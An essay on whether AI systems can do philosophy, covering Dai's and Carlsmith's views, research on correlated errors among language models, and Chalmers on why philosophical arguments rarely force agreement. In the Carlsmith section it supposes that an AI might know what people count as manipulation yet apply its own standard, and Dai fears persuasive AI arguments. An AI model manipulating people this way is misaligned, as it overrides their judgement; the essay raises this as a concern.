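The computer engineer Wei Dai, best known for work on cryptography, doubts that the same AI techniques will suit both science and philosophy. In a 2023 passage that the post quotes, Dai says it would be suspicious if they did, because people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. A commenter on the post adds that logic and set theory give a formal account of mathematics, and that Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of prediction that favours simpler explanations, gives a formal account of science. The commenter says that both accounts are imperfect but that philosophy has nothing close to either.

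Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024) compares language models doing philosophy to image generators drawing hands. Image generators then produced beautiful landscapes but drew hands with six fingers. Good pictures of hands were scarce in their training data, as good philosophy is in the data for language models. But the problem with hands was always solvable, because people understand hands, can photograph more of them and can see at once when a picture is wrong. People have no comparable explicit understanding of good philosophy, no quick way to produce more of it and no easy way to tell whether a system is improving at it. Image generators have since become much better at hands, as one would expect from the analogy.

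One commenter asked why AI systems wouldn't become competent at philosophy by default, as they learn from existing philosophy and from human ratings. The commenter also argued that people would notice if AI systems were bad at philosophy and wouldn't trust them with important decisions, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai was uncertain but worried that AI systems would become good at persuasion, and that people wouldn't know how to resist bad philosophical arguments that sound convincing. Dai also worried that technology would keep advancing faster than philosophy, which came up again in a 2026 interview with Forethought.

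Dai is right that bad philosophy is harder to notice than bad mathematics. The lack of an explicit method is a weaker objection, because human philosophers don't have one either. They learned from one another's books and arguments, much as a language model might. This suggests that AI systems could match human philosophers without anyone first working out metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how its methods work, but it gives less reason to think they would do better.

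In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai compared traditional philosophy to an endless game of debate, in which each argument meets a counterargument. Dai suggested that this makes sense if philosophy is a general way of solving problems that requires a very large amount of computation. Faster thinkers would then get further into the game but might not finish it.

Some people expect AI philosophers to keep adding possible answers instead of agreeing on one. They would rather use AI to extend science to questions that now belong to philosophy, such as how minds work, and they point out that scientists have often confirmed theories that no philosopher had thought of. The response to Gettier's article supports their prediction, since able philosophers proposed many incompatible theories to solve a clear problem. But extending science would help little with questions that no experiment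 seems to bear on.

### Philosophy done in a human way

So far, optimists and sceptics have mostly assumed that philosophical questions have correct answers. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, leaves open the possibility that some do not. He is interested in how people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, someone might ask whether their existing moral views permit medical experiments on pigs. There may be no single correct way to extend those views, but people can still care a great deal that an AI system does it in a way they would accept after careful thought. Carlsmith calls this human-like philosophy. He suspects that parts of it, especially in ethics, depend on contingent facts about human psychology, so that teaching it may be more like bringing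 someone up in a culture than teaching mathematics.

Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of human-like philosophy by default, because a superintelligence would know how humans reason and what they would accept. The greater difficulty is whether the system would be disposed to reason that way when it makes decisions. A system could know exactly what people would, on reflection, count as manipulation and still use a different standard.

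Carlsmith's main example is manipulation, because he thinks mistakes about it could be disastrous. Advanced systems may be able to predict and control people's reactions far better than any advertiser can. Many of their choices will fall between obvious brainwashing and ordinary conversation, and they can't always ask people where to draw the line. The situation may be too complicated to explain, or there may be too little time. A system may also be able to predict that people will say yes to one wording of the question and no to another, so choosing the wording already requires a judgment about manipulation.

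Carlsmith doesn't think developers must solve philosophy before they can build safe AI. People can recognise the worst behaviour, such as killing everyone, without any subtle theory, and they survive many philosophical mistakes. But he agrees that philosophy may be unusually hard to evaluate. Researchers can test methods of long-range forecasting on shorter forecasts, but they never get that kind of feedback in ethics.

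In a comment on Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai argued that much of human philosophy has to be wrong, given how much people disagree. Dai thinks developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone else, have AI systems reproduce the whole range of traditions, or find some compromise, and finds none of these acceptable. Carlsmith compares the question of whose philosophy to use with the familiar one of whose values to give an AI system, and doesn't try to answer either.

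Dai's inference is sound for a question like whether there is a god, where contradictory answers can't both be right. It is less clearly sound for a concept like manipulation, since two traditions could extend the concept differently without either making a mistake. But Dai's practical problem remains even if nobody is wrong, because developers still have to decide which way of reflecting a system will follow.

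Carlsmith's view also makes philosophical capability look easier to achieve than it may be. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral facts depend on what people would value under ideal conditions, AI systems could find them more easily, because such facts are verifiable. But nobody can observe what a person would conclude after a thousand years of careful thought, and philosophers disagree about how that person should think. Many use reflective equilibrium, going back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two fit together, while others reject this method.

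### When several AI systems agree

Both of Bentham's Bulldog's plans end with the advice to use several systems or methods and trust the answers they agree on. Agreement is good evidence if the systems tend to make different mistakes, but much weaker evidence if they tend to make the same ones, as with voters in Condorcet's theorem. AI models may share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text.

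Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a share *p* of all false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then:

share of false claims that both accept = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The first term is what chance alone would produce, and the second comes from shared mistakes. The table applies the formula to some example error rates.

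| Share of false claims each model accepts | Correlation of errors | Share that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

The two middle correlations come from an experiment with 15 models, in which Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same for the two kinds of pair. It fell from 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs to 8.9 per cent for different-family pairs with one way of reading the verdicts, and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. Judging by the table, making each model more accurate can help more than pairing it with a less similar one.

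Larger groups have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges. A standard formula for the number of independent votes they are worth gives:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

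*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. This resembles Cappelen's example of a group searching for a golden coin, in which someone has the real one but the group can't tell who.

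A model's agreement with itself can be misleading too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests that put each of a set of graduate-level science questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fifty times. On 77 per cent of the questions, the model gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time, but that answer was wrong for almost half of those questions. GPT-4.1 is now old, but a smaller check on newer Claude models found similar overconfidence. Across all the OpenAI models, agreement was a real but weak sign that an answer was right.

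Agreement between AI models may not become more informative as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), models process problems more similarly when they fail than when they succeed. If this is true of philosophy, agreement will be least informative on the hardest questions.

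A natural response is to make the systems different on purpose, and some evidence suggests that this works. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On one set of graduate-level science questions, wrong answers fell from 9.3 to 7.3 per 100. The largest drop, from 47.0 to 42.7 per 100, was on a very hard exam, but the diverse groups also left more of its questions unanswered and got slightly fewer right. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a method that learned to combine 15 models tended to give more weight to those with unusual errors than to the most accurate ones.

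These gains are small, but the experiments mixed models that already existed. Shulman's plan would vary the rules of reasoning themselves, which might make the systems' mistakes much less alike. But the plan also works against this variety, because it keeps only the rules that do best on verifiable questions. The systems that remain could reason in similar ways, and then their agreement on philosophy would count for less.

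It would also be hard to tell how much less. Researchers measure the correlation between errors by comparing answers with an answer key, and the big questions have none. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which researchers can detect without knowing the right answer. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test can't distinguish them from two models that are right. Philosophers are trained to avoid contradicting themselves, and AI philosophers presumably would be too, so the test would miss most of their shared errors.

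How strongly agreement among AI systems supports a claim depends on what else could explain the agreement. Bentham's Bulldog notes that current models agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. Since nearly all the human writing they were trained on expresses the same view, their agreement adds almost nothing to the case for it. Agreement would be stronger evidence if systems with different training and different rules of reasoning all reached a conclusion that most philosophers reject, and gave similar reasons for it. Shared training text would then be a less likely explanation, though researchers would still have to rule out a shared mistake in how developers trained the systems.

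## Why philosophical arguments rarely force agreement

An AI system that found the right answer to a big question would still have to convince people of it. Philosophers would probably treat its argument as they treat one another's, by looking for a premise to reject, and Chalmers thinks they would usually find one. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* he attributes philosophers' failure to converge partly to how easy it is to deny a premise, but he thinks this must itself have a deeper explanation.

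Philosophers can use the axioms of mathematics and the observations of science, which nobody can easily reject, but these almost never lead to a strong philosophical conclusion without a connecting premise. Suppose neuroscientists could predict a woman's choice from her brain activity several seconds before she was aware of choosing. To conclude that she didn't choose freely, a philosopher has to add the premise that a free choice must begin consciously. A compatibilist can accept the experimental result and still reject that premise.

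Scientists can avoid unwelcome conclusions too. According to the Duhem-Quine thesis, a scientist can make any theory fit any evidence by changing enough background assumptions, for example about the instruments. Chalmers replies that scientists usually agree on when such changes have become unreasonable, and then they drop the theory. Philosophers seldom reach such agreement. He thinks the more likely reason is that reasoning good enough for science gives weaker support to philosophical conclusions, not that philosophers have lower standards.

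Philosophers also disagree about how much denying a claim counts against a theory. Beebee (2018), in *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*, discusses a dialogue by David and Stephanie Lewis in which Argle holds that holes are material objects and Bargle holds that they are not. They agree that Argle's theory is clear and economical and that it conflicts with common sense. But Argle thinks its clarity and economy outweigh that conflict, and Bargle disagrees. Beebee contrasts this with an everyday disagreement about whether someone would have missed the bus if her alarm had not gone off. That person can settle the question by pointing out that she was already awake, whereas Argle has no comparable fact that would settle his dispute with Bargle.

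### The zombie argument

Chalmers is the best-known defender of an argument against physicalism that uses zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no conscious experience. The argument runs:

1. Zombies are conceivable, meaning that even ideal reasoning would find no contradiction in the idea.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible, at least in a world with different laws of nature.
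3. If zombies are possible, physicalism is false.
4. Therefore physicalism is false.

The reason for the third premise is that if physical facts settled everything, a physical duplicate of a conscious person would have to be conscious too. Most physicalists accept this and reject one of the other premises. On the 2009 survey's question about zombies, 25 per cent of philosophers gave an answer other than the three below.

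| View of zombies | Support in 2009 | What its holders deny | What the view costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconceivable | 16% | That the idea is free of contradiction | They must find a contradiction in an idea that seems coherent to most philosophers |
| Conceivable but not possible | 36% | That conceivability shows possibility | They must accept that physical facts guarantee consciousness, though no amount of reasoning from those facts would reveal it |
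| Possible | 23% | Physicalism, if they accept the rest of the argument | They must explain how a non-physical mind could affect the body |

Physicalists in the middle group often point out that people once found it conceivable that water was not H2O, although water could not have been anything else. Defenders of the argument answer that those people were really imagining some other liquid that looked like water, which is possible. This explanation doesn't seem to work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Many physicalists reply that people have a special way of thinking about their own experiences, which makes zombies seem possible when they are not. Both sides have had to say more than they first expected to, without having to say anything absurd.

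The survey also shows that most philosophers can reject an argument even if each of its premises is popular. Among those who chose one of the three answers, 79 per cent accepted that zombies are conceivable. Up to 52 per cent may have accepted that whatever is conceivable is possible, since people who find zombies inconceivable can still accept that principle. But only 31 per cent thought that zombies are conceivable and possible.

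Adding premises makes agreement harder to reach. If 80 per cent of people accept each of four premises, and accepting one makes a person neither more nor less likely to accept another, the share who accept all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 per cent. The share would be 80 per cent if the same people rejected all four, and only 20 per cent if a different fifth of people rejected each one.

### What a valid argument requires

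A person can accept that an argument is valid and still reject its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes Hartry Field's view that accepting an argument's validity only rules out believing the premises but not the conclusion. As philosophers say, one person's *modus ponens* (reasoning forward from the premises) is another person's *modus tollens* (reasoning back from the falsity of the conclusion). David Lewis reasoned in the second way about some strange conclusions in a passage quoted by Leiter Reports (2024), where he thought it far more likely that a philosophical argument had gone wrong than that any of them was true.

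For someone who is more or less confident, the requirement is:

confidence in the conclusion ≥ confidence that all the premises are true

Suppose Ann is 90 per cent confident that physicalism is false and Ben is 10 per cent confident. They can both accept that an argument against physicalism is valid without changing their confidence in its conclusion. For Ben, this requires being at most 10 per cent confident that all the premises are true. If there are four premises and he treats them as independent, he can be 56 per cent confident in each, because 0.56 to the fourth power is just under 0.1. He then thinks each premise is more likely true than false, but is still 90 per cent sure that the conclusion is false. Ann could agree with Ben about the premises, since she may have other reasons for rejecting physicalism.

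Adams and Levine define the uncertainty of a claim as the probability that it is false. They state a theorem that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, whether or not the premises are independent. The table gives the lowest confidence that a consistent person can have in the conclusion, calculated from this limit.

| Confidence in each premise | Two premises | Four premises | Ten premises |
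|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99% |
| 95% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 0% |

Mathematicians can rely on long proofs because they are almost certain of the axioms and of each step. If a philosopher's argument rests on four premises and her readers think each is 80 per cent likely to be true, it gives those who start out opposed to the conclusion almost no reason to change their minds.

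### Why negative results do better

Philosophers sometimes persuade nearly everyone, usually by showing that a theory is false. A general theory covers every case, so one counterexample refutes it. Gettier only needed readers to agree that the people in his examples lacked knowledge. To establish his own theory of knowledge, he would have needed premises that covered every case and ruled out every rival theory.

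Chalmers's other main example is a proof by David Lewis about statements of the form "if A, then B". Suppose someone rolls a fair die. Given that it lands on an even number, the probability that it lands on six is one third. It is natural to think that this is also the probability of the statement "if it lands on an even number, it lands on six". In general, the idea is that

P(if A, then B) = P(B given A)

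Lewis showed in 1976 that this rule can't hold for all statements and all reasonable states of belief. A simple version of the proof goes as follows:

1. Someone who learns that B is true becomes certain of B given A. By the rule, she gives "if A, then B" a probability of 1.
2. Someone who learns that B is false gives "if A, then B" a probability of 0, by the same reasoning.
3. Before learning either, she should average these two values, weighted by how likely B is. So P(if A, then B) = 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(not B) = P(B).
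4. By the rule, P(B given A) must therefore equal P(B), so learning A can never make B more or less likely.

For the die, this would make one third equal to one sixth. Few philosophers will give up the mathematics of probability to avoid Lewis's conclusion. But even this proof leaves a way out, and some philosophers keep a version of the original idea by denying that such "if" statements are true or false.

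Chalmers once asked philosophers on the internet for arguments that nearly everyone in the field agrees establish their conclusions. Most suggestions were arguments against fairly specific theories. One was that a perfect actor could behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any, which counts against the theory that pain is just a way of behaving. The few positive suggestions included Descartes's proof of his own existence and Hilary Putnam's argument that what words mean depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Chalmers considers these marginal as answers to big questions, and Putnam's may not have won general agreement. In the 2009 survey, 51 per cent accepted the similar view that the content of thoughts depends partly on the outside world.

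### Views that survive by changing

Refuting a theory can be real progress, as Stoljar argues, but it seldom eliminates the broader position behind it. The free-will argument in the first section used the premise that a person who could not have chosen otherwise did not choose freely. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt attacked a closely related principle about responsibility. In a standard version of his example, a scientist secretly puts a device in a man's brain that will make him vote for a certain candidate if he shows any sign of doing otherwise. The man votes for that candidate for his own reasons, and the device never operates. He could not have voted differently, but he seems fully responsible for his vote.

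Some philosophers who think that free will is incompatible with a settled past responded to Frankfurt's example by giving up a premise of their argument but keeping its conclusion. They became source incompatibilists, who hold that a free choice must originate in the person who makes it, and that no choice does if events before her birth settled it. Others deny that the example works.

David Chalmers thinks philosophical arguments mostly lead to "sophisticated disagreement". Philosophers give up the crude versions of a view and develop better ones, which then meet new objections. In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, he compared the result to a map with holes like Swiss cheese. Arguments have eliminated some versions of physicalism, dualism and idealism, but many versions of each remain.

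Several arguments together might force agreement where one can't, just as scientists rarely establish a theory with a single experiment. Chalmers finds few cases of this in philosophy, and says that someone who can reject each argument without giving up much can usually reject them all without giving up much. One reply often answers several arguments, so the small concessions don't always add up. For example, a physicalist who thinks people's way of thinking about their own experiences misleads them can use that one claim against both the zombie argument and Jackson's knowledge argument.

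The philosopher Burton Dreben went further, telling Chalmers in about 1994 that "great philosophers don't argue" and giving Frege, Russell, Wittgenstein, Carnap and Quine as examples. Chalmers takes him to mean that arguments are so easy to rebut that they distract readers from the thesis, so it is better to state the thesis and develop it. All five did argue, as Chalmers notes, but their readers may have valued the theories more than the arguments. Dreben's advice might be good for a philosopher who wants to be influential, but it is less helpful to a reader trying to decide which of two well-developed theories is true.

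### Why new methods have not helped

Over the past century or so, philosophers have borrowed from science, used more formal logic, studied how people use words, and run experiments on how people judge philosophical examples. Chalmers thinks all these methods have produced insights, but that none has recently brought agreement on the big questions. In most cases philosophers still need a premise that the method can't supply. A survey can show that most people think the man in Frankfurt's example is responsible, but concluding that he is responsible requires the further premise that most people are right. A study of how people use the word "know" can't refute a sceptic who thinks they use it too generously.

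Physics has come closer than most fields to settling a philosophical dispute. Presentists believe that only the present exists. According to special relativity, observers moving relative to one another disagree about which distant events are happening now, and nothing in the theory makes one of them right. This seems to leave no single present. Presentists can answer that there is one, but that no experiment can detect it. This is awkward to believe, and presentism still has serious defenders. Chalmers lists the argument from relativity as a partial exception to the pattern that philosophical arguments rarely force agreement.

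In *Knockdown Arguments*, Ballantyne (2013) argues that some philosophical conclusions follow from findings in other fields. Historians have established that the pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, so the world was not created five minutes ago. Geologists have established that the continents move, so motion exists, which the ancient philosopher Zeno denied. These inferences need no controversial extra premise. Ballantyne concludes that anyone who thinks other fields have conclusive arguments should accept that philosophy has some too.

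This is a good reply to the claim that philosophy has no conclusive arguments at all, but almost everyone already accepted these conclusions. A sceptic who seriously doubts that the past is real will also doubt that Peterson was born in 1925. Nobody has found an equally short argument from geology or history to the existence of God or the nature of right action.

### What it would take for an argument to succeed

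Whether philosophical arguments fail depends on whom they are supposed to convince. By one standard, an argument succeeds if it convinces nearly everyone in the field, and very few arguments for positive views have done so. Chalmers also considers a less demanding standard, by which an argument must persuade all competent agnostics, undecided people who reason about as well as many good philosophers do. Ballantyne prefers to ask what people ought to accept. He calls an argument "knockdown" if anyone who understood it, and had no reason to doubt that they understood it, would be strongly irrational to reject it. An argument could therefore be knockdown even if biased experts all rejected it.

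Van Inwagen's standard, an ideal debate before ideal agnostics, is the most elaborate. In *The Problem of Evil* (2005), he imagines an atheist who tells such an audience that an all-powerful and morally perfect being would not allow evil, that evil exists, and that God therefore does not. Her opponent needs only a story in which God has a good reason to allow evil, and which the agnostics can't rule out if they suppose that God exists. He doesn't have to show that this is God's actual reason. Van Inwagen compares this to defending a friend who left her young children alone at night, where it may be enough to suggest that one of them fell ill and she went for help.

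*Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2007) summarises van Inwagen's story about why God allows evil. In this story, God gave early humans free will because love requires it, and they used it to turn away from him. God now leaves a vast amount of evil in the world because people would otherwise have no reason to return to him. Van Inwagen thinks ideal agnostics would agree that this might well be true, and would stay agnostic. Many actual readers would not agree, and nobody can test his claim by assembling an audience of ideal agnostics.

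The rules of this debate also make failure likely, because the atheist has to establish every premise, while her opponent only has to leave one of them in reasonable doubt. Fischer and Tognazzini find it puzzling that van Inwagen rejects stricter standards because no argument could meet them, then adopts one that he thinks no argument has met. They suggest calling an argument successful if it makes a neutral agnostic more inclined to accept its conclusion. Many philosophical arguments would pass that test, but arguments on both sides of a question could pass it, so this kind of success need not bring anyone closer to agreement.

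Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly reply to van Inwagen more directly, with three arguments that they think succeed, according to Almeida's (2018) review of the book containing their paper. One is against scepticism about induction and another is against a form of consequentialism. All three refute a theory by counterexample, so they fit Chalmers's observation that negative arguments do better. They are weak evidence that anyone could establish a positive answer in the same way.

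McGrath and Kelly also argue that van Inwagen's standard gives the wrong result for the best arguments. If an argument is obviously valid and everyone knows its few premises to be true, ideal reasoners would already have drawn the conclusion, so there would be no ideal agnostics to convert and the argument would count as a failure. Hu, in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?*, replies that even a perfect logician can know two facts without ever thinking of them together. Someone may know that flowers are the reproductive structures of plants, and that people send flowers to graves, without ever concluding that people send the reproductive structures of plants to graves. Hu's reply works only if the agnostics are less than ideal before the debate begins, with ordinary powers of association and limited time to think. Even if McGrath and Kelly are right, van Inwagen could repair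 his standard and still hold that no well-known argument for a substantive thesis succeeds.

The history of philosophy is direct evidence only about whether arguments convince the field. Van Inwagen also takes it as evidence about ideal audiences because, as Hu explains, he thinks long examination by able, well-informed people comes close enough to an ideal debate. But Ballantyne notes that philosophical arguments are easy to misunderstand, so philosophers might go on disagreeing even if some arguments were conclusive.

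Most of the philosophers in the surveys had already taken sides. The historical record is better evidence about competent philosophers who are undecided. Chalmers thinks that he and Andy Clark persuaded more people that the mind can extend beyond the body, into things like notebooks, than he persuaded to give up physicalism. He suggests this is because fewer people already had a firm view about the extended mind. If firm views were the whole problem, people who came to the mind-body problem undecided should mostly end up on one side, but able philosophers who have studied the same arguments still end up on both.

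## Whether the obstacle lies in the questions or in the people asking them

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers considers seven explanations of why philosophers so seldom find premises that everyone has to accept. He thinks each may be partly correct, but that even together they leave something out. Some of the explanations are mainly about the questions, and others are mainly about the people asking them. The difference matters for AI because developers can build new kinds of thinkers but can't change what the questions are about.

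### Sciences that split off

The most popular explanation among philosophers for persistent disagreement, which Cappelen also gives, is that questions stop counting as philosophy once they are answered. Chalmers calls this disciplinary speciation, and his examples include physics and logic. If philosophers always give up a question once there is a conclusive method for answering it, the remaining questions will be the ones people disagree about.

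Chalmers accepts much of this, but points out that the new sciences often left the original big question unanswered. Psychologists have done little to settle how the mind relates to the body, and linguists have not settled the deepest questions about meaning. Logicians and physicists have come closer to answering the big questions in their fields.

The explanation also doesn't account for why these particular questions stayed in philosophy. A hospital that sends patients home as soon as they recover will have only sick people in its beds, but this doesn't explain why one patient has been there for thirty years. Chalmers finds it implausible that all questions are equally easy to settle and some have just been lucky so far, and after more than two thousand years of work on free will it is hard to disagree. Something about the remaining questions, or about how they relate to us, must make them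 harder.

### Explanations that start from the questions

Some of the questions may have no correct answer. Chalmers compares objective truth to a magnet that draws opinions together, so we have no reason to expect agreement where there is no truth. He has some sympathy with this view about ethics and about some questions of what exists, but it is much less plausible about whether there is a god. Even in ethics, it doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because if there are no moral facts, then it is true that there are none, and philosophers haven't converged on that either.

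The comparison with a magnet may also overstate how strongly truth alone draws people towards agreement. There is a correct answer to how many hairs Julius Caesar had on the day he died, but opinions don't converge on it because nobody has any evidence.

Philosophers may also disagree because they use the same word in different senses. Suppose one philosopher uses "free" for choices that nobody forced, and another uses it for choices that the past did not settle. They can argue for years about whether people are free, even though each is right in her own sense. Chalmers thinks much of the debate about free will is partly verbal, and that clarifying the words is real progress. Often, though, a disagreement remains once the words are clear. The two philosophers may agree about which choices are free in each sense and still disagree about whether anyone deserves to suffer for a crime. Chalmers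 thinks some concepts, including many moral ones, are so basic that disputes about them are quite unlikely to be verbal.

Another explanation is that philosophical claims are too far from any data. W. V. Quine pictured a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges, and philosophical claims lie far from the edges. Chalmers objects that mathematics and claims about the very small and the distant past are also remote from observation. If mathematicians can treat their axioms as data, we need to know why philosophers have nothing similar. He concludes that this explanation mostly restates the problem. He also notes that social scientists converge much less than physicists, although their subject is closer to data than philosophy is, and suspects that this is because societies are messy.

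This objection may be too quick. Cosmologists reason about the early universe through many steps, but they end with a prediction that a telescope could show to be false. No one has found a comparable chain of reasoning from consequentialism to an observation that would differ if consequentialism were false. Many big questions may have no connection to data at all, which is worse than having a distant one. This version of the explanation does account for a difference between ethics and physics, though it still needs a separate account of mathematics, where proofs take the place of observations.

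### Explanations that start from the people

Philosophers' careers, teachers and reputations affect what they believe. Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) attacked the distinction between truths of meaning and other truths, the same distinction that divided Cohen's contemporaries at Oxford and Harvard. The distinction was unpopular for decades afterwards, and Chalmers thinks this was partly due to Quine's powerful position and his influence on graduate students. By 2009, 65 per cent of the philosophers surveyed accepted it.

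Scientists have powerful teachers too, so a social explanation has to identify something different about philosophy. Chalmers mentions some candidates, such as greater rewards for disagreeing, more tolerance of dissent, or higher standards for accepting a view. He finds it hard to believe that such things account for the whole difference between the human genome project and the mind-body problem.

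*Are Philosophers Absurd?* describes another possible obstacle, which is that many philosophers distrust expert testimony about philosophy even though they specialize as scientists do. They have broken the big questions into ever smaller and more technical ones, which makes sense if they mean to build on one another's findings. A field that divides its work but doesn't pool the results would make slow progress even if its members were often right. The distrust is probably both a cause and an effect of disagreement, since it is reasonable to distrust experts who contradict one another.

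A flaw in human minds could also keep people from recognising philosophical truths. Chalmers says that if ideal reasoners would agree, some such flaw must be part of the explanation. But this tells us little until someone identifies the flaw and explains why it does more harm in philosophy than in chemistry. Smith's suggestion that experiments limit the damage from myside bias is one attempt to do both.

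The last of the seven explanations is that natural selection didn't make us good at philosophy, because philosophical ability did nothing for our ancestors' survival. But natural selection presumably didn't favor ability in abstract mathematics either, and people have done very well at that.

Chalmers thinks a full explanation needs two parts, which he compares to a lock and a key. The first is what is distinctive about philosophical questions, and the second is what in human psychology or society makes them hard for us. He also considers the possibility that they would be hard for any reasoner, but he isn't sure what that would mean or why we should expect it. He leans towards the human-centred explanation, though he regards the matter as unsolved. If he is right to lean that way, reasoners with a different psychology or society might find the questions easier.

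### Minds of the wrong kind

In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn (1993) gives a detailed account of how the obstacle might lie in the people asking the questions. He starts from Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which are questions that a given kind of creature can in principle answer, and mysteries, which it can't answer even though there is nothing strange about their subject. A question can therefore be a mystery for one species and a problem for another, whose members might even find the answer in childhood. McGinn suggests that consciousness, the self, meaning, free will and knowledge are all mysteries for human beings.

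McGinn explains this with a parable about intelligent beings who can't conceive of empty space inside an object. They understand gaps between objects but can only think of each object as continuous, so they wonder how anyone can compress a thing or cut it in two. The answer is that objects consist of small parts with gaps between them, which is elementary science to us. To these beings, division looks like a deep philosophical puzzle, and some might conclude that material objects are miraculous or unreal.

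McGinn separates two claims about such limits. According to a bias thesis, a creature's mental faculties suit some questions and not others, so it finds the others unusually difficult. According to a closure thesis, it can never answer them. He compares the mind to a Swiss army knife, where a blade made for one job can sometimes do another, but for some jobs no blade will work. He is inclined to think that in philosophy our biases amount to closure, though he says he wants readers to respect this hypothesis, not necessarily believe it.

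The beings in the parable could be brilliant and still be stuck, because they lack a particular concept, and thinking much faster would not supply it. Chalmers is therefore slightly misleading when he describes McGinn as holding that humans are not smart enough to answer the big questions. If McGinn is right, an AI system's prospects of answering them depend on how far its way of thinking differs from ours, and intelligence alone may not help. His account also doesn't cover every big question. He treats ethics and politics separately, as questions that creatures can dispute but that no scientific theory is suited to answer.

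Critics doubt that McGinn has established closure. The usual argument is that human brains evolved to deal with practical problems in our ancestors' surroundings, so we shouldn't expect them to unravel the nature of the universe. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that an answer might be psychologically hard for us to grasp without being out of our reach. Nobody can picture what quantum mechanics describes, for example, but physicists can write down the theory and use it. The beings in the parable might likewise calculate how an object would behave if it were a swarm of separate things, find that all their predictions were correct, and accept the theory while finding it unimaginable. McGinn can rule this out only by stipulating that they can't form the idea in any way. The philosopher Diana Pérez also finds his arguments inconclusive,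 especially those that assume the mind is made up of specialised modules.

### Minds that fall short

Chalmers reports a simpler argument from van Inwagen that humans aren't intelligent enough to answer the big questions. Answering them must require some level of ability. Humans can't be far above that level, or they would have made more progress by now. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they were only just at it, so they are probably below it.

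As a rough calculation, suppose human ability is 100 on some scale and the level philosophy requires is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200. The lack of progress rules out anything below 90, because people would have found those answers easily. Only ten of the remaining 110 points are within human reach, so the chance that humans can answer the questions is 10/110, or about 9 per cent.

Chalmers replies that such a coincidence has happened many times. Humans seem to be only just intelligent enough to do advanced mathematics and science, yet over the centuries they have answered an enormous range of questions in both. Perhaps a great many questions become answerable together at a certain threshold of intelligence. In the calculation, this means giving more initial probability to the levels just below 100. If half of the probability lies between 90 and 100 and the rest is spread evenly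 over the scale, the chance that humans can answer the questions rises from 9 to 68 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on the initial probabilities, which supports Chalmers's verdict that neither answer is clearly more likely. He recommends that philosophers continue as if humans can answer the questions, since that is the only way to find out whether they can.

Some evidence counts against intelligence being the main obstacle. Chalmers observes that the most able philosophers disagree about the big questions roughly as much as other philosophers do. If more ability brought people closer to the answers, we might expect the best philosophers to agree a little more. A defender of van Inwagen can say that everyone is too far below the level of intelligence required for the differences between people to matter. That is possible, but it makes the view very difficult to test on human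 beings.

More intelligent thinkers might help show whether the obstacle lies in the questions or in the people asking them. Chalmers says that if humans fall short, they could improve their own intelligence or rely on the successive generations of artificial thinkers described in the first section, known as an intelligence explosion.

### What an ideal reasoner could know

Greater intelligence would help only if reasoning can reach the answers at all. Chalmers believes it can, because of a claim he defends in his book *Constructing the World* and calls the scrutability thesis. Let F stand for all the fundamental empirical truths, which describe the basic properties and laws of nature. According to the thesis, for every truth T:

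an ideal reasoner could know, without any further observation, that if F then T

Someone who knew where every particle was and how particles behave could in principle work out that there is water in a certain glass. Chalmers thinks that a reasoner who knew the fundamental truths and made no mistakes could likewise work out philosophical truths, such as whether people have free will.

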